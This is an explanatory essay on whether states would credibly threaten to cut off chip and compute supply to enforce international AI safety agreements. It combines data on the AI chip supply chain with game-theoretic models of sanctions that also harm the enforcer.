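# Would anyone cut off compute to enforce AI safety rules? Threats that also hurt the enforcer

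## What a compute chokepoint is and how using it harms the holder

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips. A few firms in a few countries make nearly all of these chips, and a single firm makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Several proposals for international rules on AI rely on this concentration, because a state that broke the rules could lose its supply. If a group of states agreed not to train models above a certain size, and an inspector reported that one of them had done so, the country whose firms supply that state's chips would have to decide whether to stop deliveries. If it stopped them, those firms would lose sales, and the other state might retaliate and would probably spend more on making its own chips. Continuing deliveries would have no immediate downside, but the other members would see a state break the limit and still get chips.

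Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity behind AI. A cutoff means stopping the supply of chips, chip-making machines, servicing or rented computing power. The supplying country in the example is the enforcer, the state that broke the limit is the target, and any harm the cutoff does to the enforcer is self-harm. A threat is credible if the target expects the enforcer to carry it out. The more self-harm the target foresees, the more reason it has to think the enforcer is bluffing.

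An agreement of this kind needs a rule, a way to detect violations and a response to them, and each can fail while the others work. Harm to the enforcer is a problem only for the response. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to use. Physical inspection of data centres and export controls both get the top rating. The inspector in the example could therefore do the job well, and the supplier could have a legal tool to respond with, but the supplier still might not use it.

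### Who holds what

The supply chain begins with chip design, where the American company Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, according to Edward Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC also does the packaging, which joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only three firms make this memory in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 percent and 33 percent of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

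TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that ASML in turn depends on German suppliers for light sources and optics. Chip designers also depend on software that comes mostly from American firms.

The data centres are at the far end of the supply chain. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All except Meta rent capacity to others through large cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that count leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

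Nvidia could stop shipping chips, and TSMC could refuse to make chips that a target had designed for itself. Memory firms could withhold memory. ASML could withhold new machines, as well as engineers and spare parts for machines it has already sold. A cloud company could close the target's account.

A government would order the cutoff, but a firm, often in another country, would lose the business. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes an American rule that lets Washington forbid a foreign company to sell chips to China if the company made them with American equipment. The "holder" of a compute chokepoint is therefore usually a coalition, some of whose members did not choose to cut off supply.

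### New supply and the installed stock

Proposals to "cut off" a violator do not always specify whether this involves stopping deliveries or disabling hardware the violator already has.

When a supplier stops shipping finished chips, the target's data centres keep running. The target still has the forbidden model and could train another on the same machines. It does lose growth, which is a large loss at present because the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A state with 10 percent of the world's compute on the day of the cutoff would have about 4 percent a year later if everyone else kept up that pace and it added nothing. That is a heavy penalty for a state that wants to stay at the frontier, but it will not stop a training run that starts next month.

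A cutoff takes longer to affect the target when it is made further up the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so an order to stop fabrication would take roughly four months to reduce deliveries. Refusing to sell lithography machines would take longer still, because factories could keep producing with the machines they have. Refusing to service those machines can take effect sooner, because it affects equipment the target has already bought. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), a Chinese business report on ASML's results, puts servicing and upgrades at €3.3 billion of the company's €11.7 billion income in the third quarter of 2026. How soon a factory would suffer without servicing depends on its spare parts and the skill of its staff.

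Disabling installed compute is easy where the target rents it. Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts, and Ansari counts this among the tools ready for use, though the customer can move to a provider in another jurisdiction and suspension does not affect chips that the customer owns. For those chips, engineers have proposed remote off-switches that depend on a cryptographic licence, which some authority would renew periodically. In one design, the chip would drop to 1 percent of its performance when the licence ran out. Nobody has a working version fit for this purpose. Ansari relies on an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take 4 more years to get enough of the new chips into use. Counting from the spring of 2026, that means somewhere between late 2031 and 2034. Many states would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government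 could switch off. The closest thing to an existing off-switch is for lithography machines. Pham and Scholten write that ASML and TSMC have reportedly built a system to disable them remotely after a hostile takeover.

So at the end of 2026, the supplier in the example can cut off new chips and close the target's cloud accounts, but it cannot turn off data centres the target owns.

### When dominance amounts to a chokepoint

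A country needs more than a large market share to coerce others. Fishman, who directs a centre on geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sets three tests for this power. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must dominate the market. The target must be unable to find substitutes in the short term. And the holder must be able to inflict substantial pain on the target "while suffering minimal self-harm".

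His examples show how a position can pass one test and fail another. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so China's dominance gave it no lasting leverage. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere. But one economist estimated that a 25 percent tariff on Canadian goods would cost American households about $700 each, and the United States exempted most of the trade soon after announcing the tariff.

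Chinese rare earths, the metals used in high-performance magnets, are a clear example of a chokepoint. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting the metals and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one of these metals, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. Even if that figure were ten times too high, China would give up far less in export earnings than the United States would lose.

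By this definition, a supplier that would badly hurt itself by cutting off compute does not hold a chokepoint, however large its market share. Advanced chips and lithography pass the first test easily and will pass the second for some years. The third is harder to settle, because self-harm depends on the state of the market and on who the target is. Stopping sales to a small country with no leverage would barely hurt the enforcer. Stopping sales to China, the target that most writing on this subject considers, would hurt it more. Fishman adds that the outcome also depends on which side can endure more damage, and he thinks Washington has shown a low tolerance for economic pain.

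### Four channels of self-harm

The most visible cost is lost revenue. After Washington tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had been selling in China, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, with none sold in China, according to company results cited in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But other customers made up nearly all of the difference, and Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1 percent that quarter, to $33.8 billion.

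ASML is in a similar position. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. That is roughly €9 billion, based on ASML's forecast of €44 to €45 billion for the year. But ASML cannot build machines fast enough. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reported the warning in October, and ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity for the main type of extreme ultraviolet machine by 30 percent for 2027, from around 65 in 2026. It could sell much of what it withheld from one buyer to another. A cutoff would therefore cost less revenue during the present shortage than in an ordinary year, and much less than in a slump. A target judging whether the threat is real would have to forecast the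 chip market as well as the enforcer's intentions.

Retaliation can hurt the holder even if the chip market does not. TrendForce notes that ASML's machines contain components that need rare earths from China, so a Chinese government that lost access to chips could respond by withholding those materials from the company whose monopoly made the cutoff possible. It could also pick a target outside the industry. In 2025, Ford briefly closed a car factory because it lacked magnets after China restricted rare earths in response to American tariffs. The loss then falls on people who had no part in the chip trade, and they too can put pressure on their government by voting and lobbying.

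When the target finds substitutes, the harm to the holder comes more slowly and falls more on its future leverage than on this year's earnings. Epoch AI found that when official sales of Nvidia chips to China paused over the H20, Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. One result is a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Huawei chips, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that a bill before the US Congress to restrict the company's sales further would speed up China's work on competing machines. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, but investors seem to share the worry. Huxiu reports that a rumour in July of a Chinese advance in lithography sent equipment makers' shares down sharply.

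Substitution appears limited so far, which favours the enforcer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, and China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 was only partly a substitute, since a teardown found that it contained a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A target that lost its supply today would therefore be short of computing power for several years. But the enforcer could not count on the threat being as strong in the 2030s, which is about when the off-switches might be ready.

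The remaining harm falls on allies and on firms at home. Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped about $1.4 billion worth of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American controls cut it off from them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The harm may not have lasted, because American chip designers were soon buying nearly all the memory available, and Samsung's share of the market more than doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But an ally can't know in advance that its firms will recover. If South Korea or the Netherlands refuses to go along the next time, the coalition no longer dominates the market, and the position fails the first of Fishman's tests as well as the third.

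### The threat and its execution

A threat that works does the enforcer little harm, because the target stays under the limit, deliveries continue and nobody loses a sale. The enforcer suffers most of the harm described above only if the threat fails and it has to carry it out. By then the forbidden model exists and stopping deliveries will not remove it, so the enforcer needs another reason for the cutoff, such as getting the target to shut the model down or discouraging other states from training one.

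A chokepoint can harm its holder even before a cutoff, because other countries start looking for substitutes. Fishman observes that European governments are paying for "sovereign clouds" beyond American reach, although Washington has not used its hold on cloud services against them. They are reacting to the possibility that it could. A treaty that named a compute cutoff as its penalty would give every member the same reason to prepare, including members with no intention of cheating.

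No government has yet imposed chip controls to enforce an AI safety agreement. The American controls on sales to China serve national security and competition. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in 2022 that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and Fishman classes the controls as attrition, meant to hold back China's capabilities whatever Beijing did. An enforcer that wants to deter a target should let it grow dependent on the enforcer's chips and hold the cutoff in reserve, while one that wants to weaken the target should cut it off now. The United States has mostly taken the second approach with China, so it can no longer threaten to withhold the chips it already refuses to sell.

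## Models of a penalty that costs both sides

Economists developed much of the theory of mutually harmful penalties with debt, trade and pollution in mind. A compute cutoff has the same structure, and no court can settle the dispute between the enforcer and the target. The models assume that each side looks ahead and expects the other to do the same, which real governments do less consistently. They still help identify when a threat that also hurts the enforcer is worth carrying out, which depends only partly on how much it hurts the enforcer.

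### One round, or a known number of rounds

In the simplest game, the target decides whether to stay under the agreed limit on training. The enforcer sees what the target did and decides whether to cut off the target's chips for a year. Compliance is worth 10 to the enforcer, and it loses 40 if it imposes the cutoff. Once the target has broken the rule, the enforcer can lose 40 by acting or lose nothing more by doing nothing. It therefore does nothing, and the target, expecting this, breaks the rule. How badly the cutoff would hurt the target makes no difference, because the cutoff never happens. Reducing the enforcer's loss from 40 to 1 doesn't help either, because the enforcer would still lose something by acting and gain nothing in return.

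Repeating the game changes nothing if both sides know which round is the last. Suppose the agreement runs for exactly ten years. In the tenth year there are no later rounds to influence, so the target violates and the enforcer does nothing, whatever happened before. A cutoff in the ninth year therefore cannot bring about compliance in the tenth, so the enforcer will not impose one then either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year, and so on back to the first. Eaton and Engers (1990), in *Sanctions*, prove that if both sides choose simultaneously and the number of rounds is finite, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone) has no compliance and no penalties.

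Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, attaches little importance to this unravelling because it can disappear if the two sides do not share a firm belief about when the last round will come. With a compute chokepoint, they usually do not. The chokepoint will probably erode as the target learns to make its own chips, but nobody can name the year.

An enforcer may have a reason to act early even when the dispute has a known end. *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) models two governments that dispute part of the target's output over two periods. They always settle in the second period, since sanctions would destroy output that they could share. They may fight in the first because the result can change their positions in the second, but only if the two sides together expect to be better off in the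 second period after a fight than after a settlement. This could happen, for instance, if a clear winner lets both spend less on preparing for the next dispute. A chip cutoff might well have the opposite effect, as a target that lost its supply would probably spend more on becoming independent.

### When the future is worth the cost

Now suppose the agreement has no fixed end. After a violation, a one-year cutoff would make the target comply permanently, and without a cutoff it would keep violating. By imposing the cutoff, the enforcer loses 40 now and gains 10 a year from next year onwards.

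What that stream is worth today depends on the discount factor d, the present value of one unit that arrives in a year. The first payment is worth 10d, the second 10d², and the whole series adds up to 10d/(1 − d). The cutoff pays if

10d/(1 − d) > 40, which means d > 0.8.

The cutoff does the same damage whether d is 0.9 or 0.7. With d = 0.9, the enforcer gains 90 from restored compliance, more than twice what it loses from the cutoff. With d = 0.7, it gains 23.3, which is less than it loses, so it prefers to tolerate the violations.

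The discount factor d reflects both the enforcer's impatience and the chance that its leverage disappears. Suppose an enforcer values next year at 0.95 of this year and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the target will find a substitute supply. Its d is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and restored compliance is worth about 59. If the chance of a substitute rises to 20 percent a year, d falls to 0.76 and the gain falls to about 32, which is less than the 40 the enforcer loses from the cutoff. At d = 0.9, five years of restored compliance are worth 36.9 and six are worth 42.2, so the enforcer needs six years to recover its loss. A cutoff that lasted through 2027 would have to secure compliance until the end of 2033, and the enforcer's hold on advanced lithography may not last that long.

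The example assumes that a year without chips brings the target back into compliance. The target will comply only if it expects the enforcer to cut off chips again after the next violation. If it expects the enforcer to give up after a year, it will wait out the cutoff, and an enforcer that foresees this will not start one. Either set of expectations is self-consistent.

More generally, under the Folk Theorem, a standard result on endlessly repeated games, almost any outcome can last if both sides are patient enough and each does better than the worst the other could force on it. These outcomes include a world with no compliance and no penalties, and may include complete compliance. Eaton and Engers note that when the parties are very patient, the enforcer's own loss from the penalty doesn't affect the result, because any finite loss is worth bearing for a permanent improvement. The limit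 on compliance then depends on how much the penalty hurts the target. If it hurts the target less than full compliance would, the enforcer can get compliance only up to the point where the target would be equally willing to suffer the penalty forever.

That result is only weakly encouraging for enforcement, because a theory that permits nearly any outcome can't predict whether a threat will work. Eaton and Engers apply two stricter tests. One accepts only outcomes that finite games approach as they get longer. The other lets each side react only to things that still affect its payoffs, not to past conduct itself. When both sides choose at the same time, zero compliance is the only outcome that passes either test.

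Fearon adds the time it takes to notice a violation. In his model two states each face a temptation to cheat. Write g for what a state earns per year by cheating undetected, v for what it earns by complying, c for what it loses per year once cooperation has collapsed, r for its discount rate and L for the delay before the other side can detect and respond. Cheating pays g until the response comes and −c for ever after. A state will keep the agreement if

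rL ≤ ln((g + c)/(g − v)).

With g = 2 and v = c = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.51. A state that discounts the future at 10 percent a year will then comply if it expects a response within about five years, while one that discounts at 50 percent will comply only if it expects a response within one year. Better inspection can therefore make up for some impatience.

In Fearon's model, patience also delays agreement. States must settle an agreement's terms before they can enforce it, and those that care more about the future hold out longer for better terms. Suppose two candidate deals differ by half the value at stake, and each side loses 0.5 a year while they argue. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay before agreement is 3.3 years at a discount rate of 10 percent and 6.7 years at 5 percent. Patient governments, which are the most able to make a cutoff credible, may therefore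 be slow to sign the treaty that would call for it.

### Penalties that end when the target complies

Governments rarely choose their policies at the same moment. They set a policy, watch how the other side responds, and revise it later. Eaton and Engers model this by having the two sides take turns, and the outcome depends heavily on what happens to a penalty when the target changes its behavior.

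A non-contingent penalty, such as a two-year export ban that can't be lifted early, stays in force until the enforcer's next decision, whatever the target does in the meantime. A contingent penalty ends as soon as the target complies. Eaton and Engers imagine a legislature that votes on sanctions only occasionally but instructs the executive to lift them once the target complies. Their example is the American law that tied normal trade status to free emigration.

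With non-contingent penalties, the enforcer gets compliance only if it actually imposes them from time to time. If the target always complied with no penalty in force, imposing one could not increase compliance, so the enforcer would never do it, and the target would have no reason to comply. The two sides can instead repeat a cycle in which the enforcer imposes the penalty, the target complies, the enforcer lifts the penalty, and the target violates again. If both are patient enough, this can go on indefinitely, with a penalty in force half the time and compliance half the time. There is also an equilibrium with no compliance and no penalties.

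With a contingent penalty, the enforcer instead sets a threshold, and the penalty applies only if the target's compliance falls below it. The target sees the threshold before deciding how far to comply. As long as the target meets it, no penalty follows and the enforcer loses nothing, so the threat alone can be enough to secure compliance.

This needs some commitment, because once the enforcer sets the threshold, it must be unable to change it until the target has replied. But even a very short commitment is enough to avoid the unravelling. In the last round of a finite game, the enforcer has already set the threshold when the target moves, so the target faces a real penalty that doesn't depend on a later decision the enforcer would rather not make. Eaton and Engers checked that their main equilibrium can survive in games with a fixed end.

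A chip agreement could use the same device. The penalty would be contingent on the inspector's findings if export licences lapsed when the inspector reported a violation and were restored when the inspector cleared the target. But if officials had to decide what to do after each report, the enforcer would again prefer to do nothing.

### How much compliance a costly threat can buy

Compliance need not be all or nothing. A target might accept a looser cap on training than the enforcer wanted, or fewer inspectors. Eaton and Engers let it choose any level a between 0 and 1, where each unit it gives up is a unit the enforcer gains. With s equal to 1 when the penalty is in force and 0 otherwise, the payoffs in each period of their linear example are

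enforcer: a − s(F_S + C_S·a)

target: −a − s(F_T − C_T·a).

F_S is the enforcer's loss from the penalty when the target does not comply at all, and F_T is the target's loss. C_S is how much the enforcer's loss grows as compliance goes from 0 to 1, and C_T is how much the target's loss shrinks. If compliance were a payment of money and the penalty shrank both economies by the same proportion, the enforcer would have more to lose as the payment grew, and the target would have less.

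When the two sides are equally and very patient, compliance settles at

a = (F_T − F_S)/(C_T + C_S).

At this level, one more period of the penalty would hurt both sides equally. If the target offers less, it has more to lose from a stand-off than the enforcer does, so the enforcer can hold out for more. If the enforcer asks for more, it has more to lose than the target does, so it will settle.

When F_T = 0.9, C_S = C_T = 0.5 and F_S = 0.3, compliance settles at 0.6, and each side would lose 0.6 in a period of penalty. If F_S doubles to 0.6, compliance falls to 0.3. If F_S reaches 0.9, the threat produces no compliance. The enforcer never imposes the penalty in any of these cases, so an observer would see no sanctions and could easily miss that self-harm had halved what the enforcer got. The threat weakens gradually here as the harm to the enforcer grows, whereas in the one-shot game any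 such harm destroys it.

The result also depends on how patient the two sides are relative to each other. If the enforcer discounts the future twice as fast as the target, the formula gives 0.2 when F_S is 0.3 and zero when F_S is 0.6. In the article that grew out of the paper, also called *Sanctions*, Eaton and Engers (1992) combine patience and suffering into what they call toughness. What the enforcer can extract depends on which side is tougher. Fishman's doubt about Washington's tolerance for economic pain concerns toughness in this sense.

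With the same numbers there is a second equilibrium, in which the enforcer refuses anything below 0.9, the most the target would give to avoid suffering the penalty forever. If both sides are patient, the harm to the enforcer then hardly matters. But this equilibrium depends on the game having no end, since finite games do not approach it as they get longer.

It also explains the oddest finding in the paper, that a harsher penalty can achieve less. When F_T is 1, F_S is 0.5 and both C's are 0.5, the enforcer can get full compliance. If the penalty becomes slightly harsher, so that F_T exceeds 1, the most the enforcer can get drops to about half. A demand for full compliance is credible only if the enforcer would gain nothing by settling for slightly less. That is true if the target would reject slightly easier terms too. But a target that faces a harsh enough penalty would accept those terms.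 Knowing this, the enforcer would rather settle for them and avoid the harm the penalty would do to it, so its demand for full compliance is no longer credible.

This result is a weak reason to choose a mild cutoff over a severe one. The equilibrium at one half also exists at F_T = 1, and the harsher penalty removes the better alternative. But the result does show that a penalty that hurts the target more need not increase compliance.

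This model leaves out much that matters for chips. It has a single enforcer, but cutting off compute requires a coalition. It treats each side as a single actor, so no group bears the cost for the rest, as American farmers did in the grain embargo against the Soviet Union. It also assumes that firms do not evade the penalty and that each side knows the other's costs. Uncertainty about resolve can overturn the results. *Threats and Promises* (Eaton and Engers, 1994) shows that a target may even violate the rules to look harder to deter than it is.

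### Why creditors might get nothing

*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) seems to contradict all this. Its enforcers are banks, and the target is a poor country that owes them more than it will willingly repay. The country produces goods that are worth more abroad than at home. If it ships them without the banks' agreement, the banks can seize cargoes and harass its trade. The country then loses a share β of its export revenue, and the banks collect a share α of it. The two sides take turns proposing how much the country should pay to ship without interference.

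The country and the banks always agree at once. A seizure would waste money they could divide, so the banks never carry one out, and the threat affects only the terms of the deal. The banks' share of the revenue is the smallest of three numbers: the share a seizure would cost the country (β), the share of the goods' foreign value that comes from trading them, and a bargaining share that depends on how impatient each side is. If the country discounts the future at 10 percent, the banks at 5 percent, and goods in storage spoil at 5 percent, the bargaining share is 60 percent. For goods worth three times as much abroad as at home, the banks would then get 60 percent whether a seizure cost the country 70 percent of its revenue or 95 percent. As in Eaton and Engers's model, greater power to hurt adds nothing beyond a certain point, though for a different reason.

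All of this requires α to be positive, so that the banks make some money from a seizure. Bulow and Rogoff write in a footnote that if the banks would lose money, the threat is not credible and the banks "will not be paid a peso".

Eaton and Engers note that their result differs from Bulow and Rogoff's. The difference comes from two assumptions in Bulow and Rogoff's model. Banks decide whether to seize a cargo after the country has shipped it, with no prior commitment, and production stops at some distant date, which Bulow and Rogoff assume to exclude equilibria that depend on an endless future. Each seizure is therefore a one-shot decision, and a bank that would lose money on it lets the ship go. An enforcer can avoid this result if it can commit itself before the target moves, even briefly, or if both sides expect to deal with each other indefinitely and the target expects the enforcer to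 persist.

Current government export licensing is closer to the banks' position than to that of Eaton and Engers's enforcer, because officials decide case by case and can reverse themselves. An enforcer that stops selling chips also collects nothing from the target, so its α is negative unless it can sell the same chips elsewhere for as much. In a shortage like that of 2026, it nearly can. The model suggests that a cutoff threat is most believable when the supplier has other buyers waiting, although the sharp change at zero, with 60 percent on one side and nothing on the other, should not be taken literally.

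Bulow and Rogoff also observe that people outside the dispute lose when trade stops. If those losses are large enough, the banks and the debtor can extract money from the creditor country's taxpayers in return for reaching a deal. A chip company and its foreign customer could similarly make the enforcing government pay one or both of them to reach a deal.

### Cancelling a penalty once it is due

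For the enforcer with d = 0.9, a year of cutoff was well worth the loss. Suppose the target has broken the rule and, just before the cutoff starts, offers to comply immediately if the enforcer skips it. Accepting saves the enforcer 40 and brings its 10 one year sooner, while the target keeps its chips, so both are better off. But if the target can count on making this offer after every violation, the threat will not deter it from the first one.

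*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies which punishments survive offers of this kind. Its simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a player who cheats alone earns 3 and leaves the other with −1. The usual threat is to answer one act of cheating with endless mutual cheating, but then both players would earn 0 and would rather forgive and go back to earning 2. A punishment that does survive requires the offender to cooperate for some rounds while the victim cheats, so the offender gets −1 and the victim 3 in each of those rounds. The victim has no reason to call this off because it pays more than normal cooperation.

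The general condition is that the punisher must earn at least as much while punishing as it would in normal times. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof and fixed it with slightly stricter conditions, without changing the idea.

A bare cutoff fails this condition. Eaton and Engers work out a penalty that meets it in their own setting, in the version where both sides choose at the same time. The target must comply fully while the penalty is in force, so that the enforcer's extra gain makes up for its self-harm. The enforcer can then sustain compliance of at most F_T/(F_T + F_S + C_S) in normal times. With the earlier numbers, that is 0.53 when F_S is 0.3 and 0.45 when it is 0.6. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.6 and 0.3 because the game is different, but self-harm again reduces the compliance the enforcer can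 sustain without eliminating it.

For an agreement on compute, this suggests that a violator should have to accept stricter terms than it originally agreed to before its supply returns to normal. It might accept a lower cap for some years, or admit inspectors to more sites. If it only has to return to the old terms, both governments will be tempted to skip the penalty.

Theorists have not settled how much weight to give renegotiation. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* notes that earlier theories leave out what happens when one side rejects the other's proposal. An enforcer may turn down an offer that would benefit it today if it expects to get better terms by refusing. It may also have to consider other potential violators, who are not party to the bargain but will notice if it forgives the first one.

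### Violations that nobody can undo

The enforcer in the worked example accepts the loss from a cutoff because it restores compliance. That makes sense when the violation is ongoing, such as running more chips than the agreement allows or keeping inspectors out. But later compliance can't undo the completion of a dangerous model. If there is no compliance left to restore, the 10 a year becomes zero, and the cutoff is a pure loss whether d is 0.9 or 0.99. For this violation, the two governments are in the one-shot game, even though they may deal with each other for another century.

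Eaton and Engers do analyse irreversible acts, but these are concessions by the target, such as releasing a hostage or ceding territory. When the target concedes, it loses 1, the enforcer gains 1, and the dispute ends. Suppose the discount factor d is 0.9 for both. If the penalty takes less than 0.1 per period from the target, it is useless, because the target loses less by suffering it for ever than by conceding. If it takes more than 1 per period, they call it "brutally effective", because the target would concede to avoid a single period of it. The enforcer will not accept a loss of more than 0.9 to impose the penalty for one period, since the concession arrives only in the next. When the target's loss per period is between 0.1 and 1, there can be an equilibrium in which the target never concedes and the enforcer never acts, as well as others in which the target concedes. In games with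 a fixed end, only the equilibrium with no concession and no penalty exists.

Even a strong penalty may not make the target give in at once. If the penalty costs the target more than about 0.21 per period, a target that was certain to face it next period would give in now. But the enforcer could then rely on the prospect of that later penalty and skip the present one, and if it always skipped, the target would have no penalty to expect. When the enforcer can only impose or withhold a fixed penalty, it resolves this by acting unpredictably, and the target may hold out for a while. A few months of delay do little harm in an extradition dispute, but they could be long enough to finish a training run.

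These results apply to AI only when a violator can still comply, for example by dismantling a data centre or abandoning a half-trained model. In Eaton and Engers's game, the enforcer has a reason to keep up the pressure until the target complies. If the violation is irreversible, that reason disappears as soon as the target completes it.

Most real violations would be a mixture. The finished model cannot be unmade, but a cutoff might prevent the target from training a more dangerous one next year. Suppose that after the first model exists, renewed compliance is worth 3 a year to the enforcer instead of 10. At d = 0.9, that compliance is worth 27 in total, less than the 40 the enforcer loses from the cutoff. The enforcer would need a discount factor above 0.93 to go ahead, even though the same loss was worth bearing to stop an ongoing violation.

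The enforcer's best chance is therefore before the model is finished, when stopping is still worth the full amount. A cutoff of new chips would not halt the run by force, so the threat has to persuade the other side to stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two blocs that can keep to an agreement, which preserves the balance of power, or race, which risks a catastrophe for both. The most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first adds least to a side's chance of winning the race. An agreement that kept each side's chip stock small, or exposed a forbidden run in its first week, would do well by this measure even if the penalty were weak.

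Formal work on AI agreements has begun to include such timing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a restraint agreement in which each country has limited time to respond before the other's lead matters. Its calculations cover a single finite agreement. The paper suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because a longer future supports cooperation, but it does not solve the cases with renewal or renegotiation. The older models' results on whether a costly penalty is credible differ most over these two features.

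All of these models also assume that the target gains by violating if nobody punishes it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper treats the race to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer joint restraint and races only because it fears that others will. Rational states in that position would hardly need enforcement, because they would comply if they were confident that the others were complying. Inspectors can provide that confidence without threats. The argument depends on governments seeing the danger to themselves. A government that believes it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to violate, and many more would be tempted if the limit were set well below superintelligence.

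## Models of signals, reputation and commitment

Most of the models so far assume that each side knows what the other stands to lose. In practice, the target doesn't know how much harm the enforcer would accept to stop a forbidden training run. The enforcer can't prove its resolve by announcing it, because a government with no intention of acting would announce the same thing. The target has to guess how likely the cutoff is and decide whether the violation is worth the risk.

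### How likely the cutoff has to look

Suppose the target saves 15 now by violating the rules and would lose 60 from a cutoff a year later. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 54 today. If the target puts the chance of a cutoff at p, its expected loss is 54p. The threat therefore deters it when 54p is more than 15, or when p is above about 0.28.

Schelling (1960), an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, gives the general rule. Let compliance be worth 0 to the target and an unpunished violation 1, and let X be the target's loss, on the same scale, from a punished violation. The threat works if the probability of carrying it out exceeds 1/(1 + X). Here the target gains 15 from an unpunished violation and loses 39 from a punished one, both relative to compliance, so X is 39/15 = 2.6 and the threshold is again 1/3.6, or about 0.28.

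So a target may still comply if it thinks there is a 60 or 70 percent chance that the enforcer is bluffing. The threshold rises when the penalty is slow or the prize is large. If the cutoff came five years after the violation, the target would comply only if it thought the cutoff at least 42 percent likely. If the violation instead saved 45, the threshold would be 83 percent, and above 54 even a certain cutoff would not deter the target. A government that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive lead over its rivals may well be in that position.

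Self-harm matters because it changes p, the target's estimate of the probability that the enforcer will act. Suppose the target knows that a cutoff would do 40 units of harm to the enforcer, but doesn't know what the enforcer would gain by enforcing the rule and considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The enforcer will act if its gain is above 40, so p is 0.6. If self-harm rises to 70, p falls to 0.3, which is still just enough to deter the target. The target starts to violate the rule only when self-harm exceeds 72. A target with more to gain from the violation would stop complying at a lower level of self-harm.

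### Sinking costs and tying hands

An enforcer can make its threat more credible by doing something that a bluffing government would find too damaging. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this.

The enforcer can sink a cost, which means giving up something in advance that it won't recover whatever the target does. Suppose the target's compliance is worth 100 to a resolute government and 30 to a reluctant one. Before the agreement takes effect, the government orders its chip companies to forgo sales worth 35. A reluctant government would not do this even if it were sure to be believed, because it would lose 35 to gain 30, so the target can conclude that it faces a resolute one. The lost sales reveal what the government would have done anyway, without making a later cutoff any easier or harder.

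An enforcer that signals its resolve by giving up sales to the target weakens its own threat, because the target starts looking for substitutes and the enforcer has less left to withhold. Giving up sales to other customers would show the same resolve without weakening the threat, but it seems unlikely that any government would ask its firms to do that.

The other way is for the enforcer to tie its hands, so that it would lose by backing down later. In the one-round game of the previous section, the enforcer lost 40 by imposing a cutoff and nothing by letting the violation pass. Now suppose it has deposited 50 with the other members of the agreement, who by law keep the money if an inspector reports a violation and exports continue. After a violation, the enforcer would lose 40 by acting and 50 by not acting, so it acts. If the target complies, the enforcer gets its deposit back and has lost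 nothing by sending the signal. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists "putting up forfeits" among four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The others are to bind oneself irrevocably, to make the victim unsure what would be rational, and to appear irrational.

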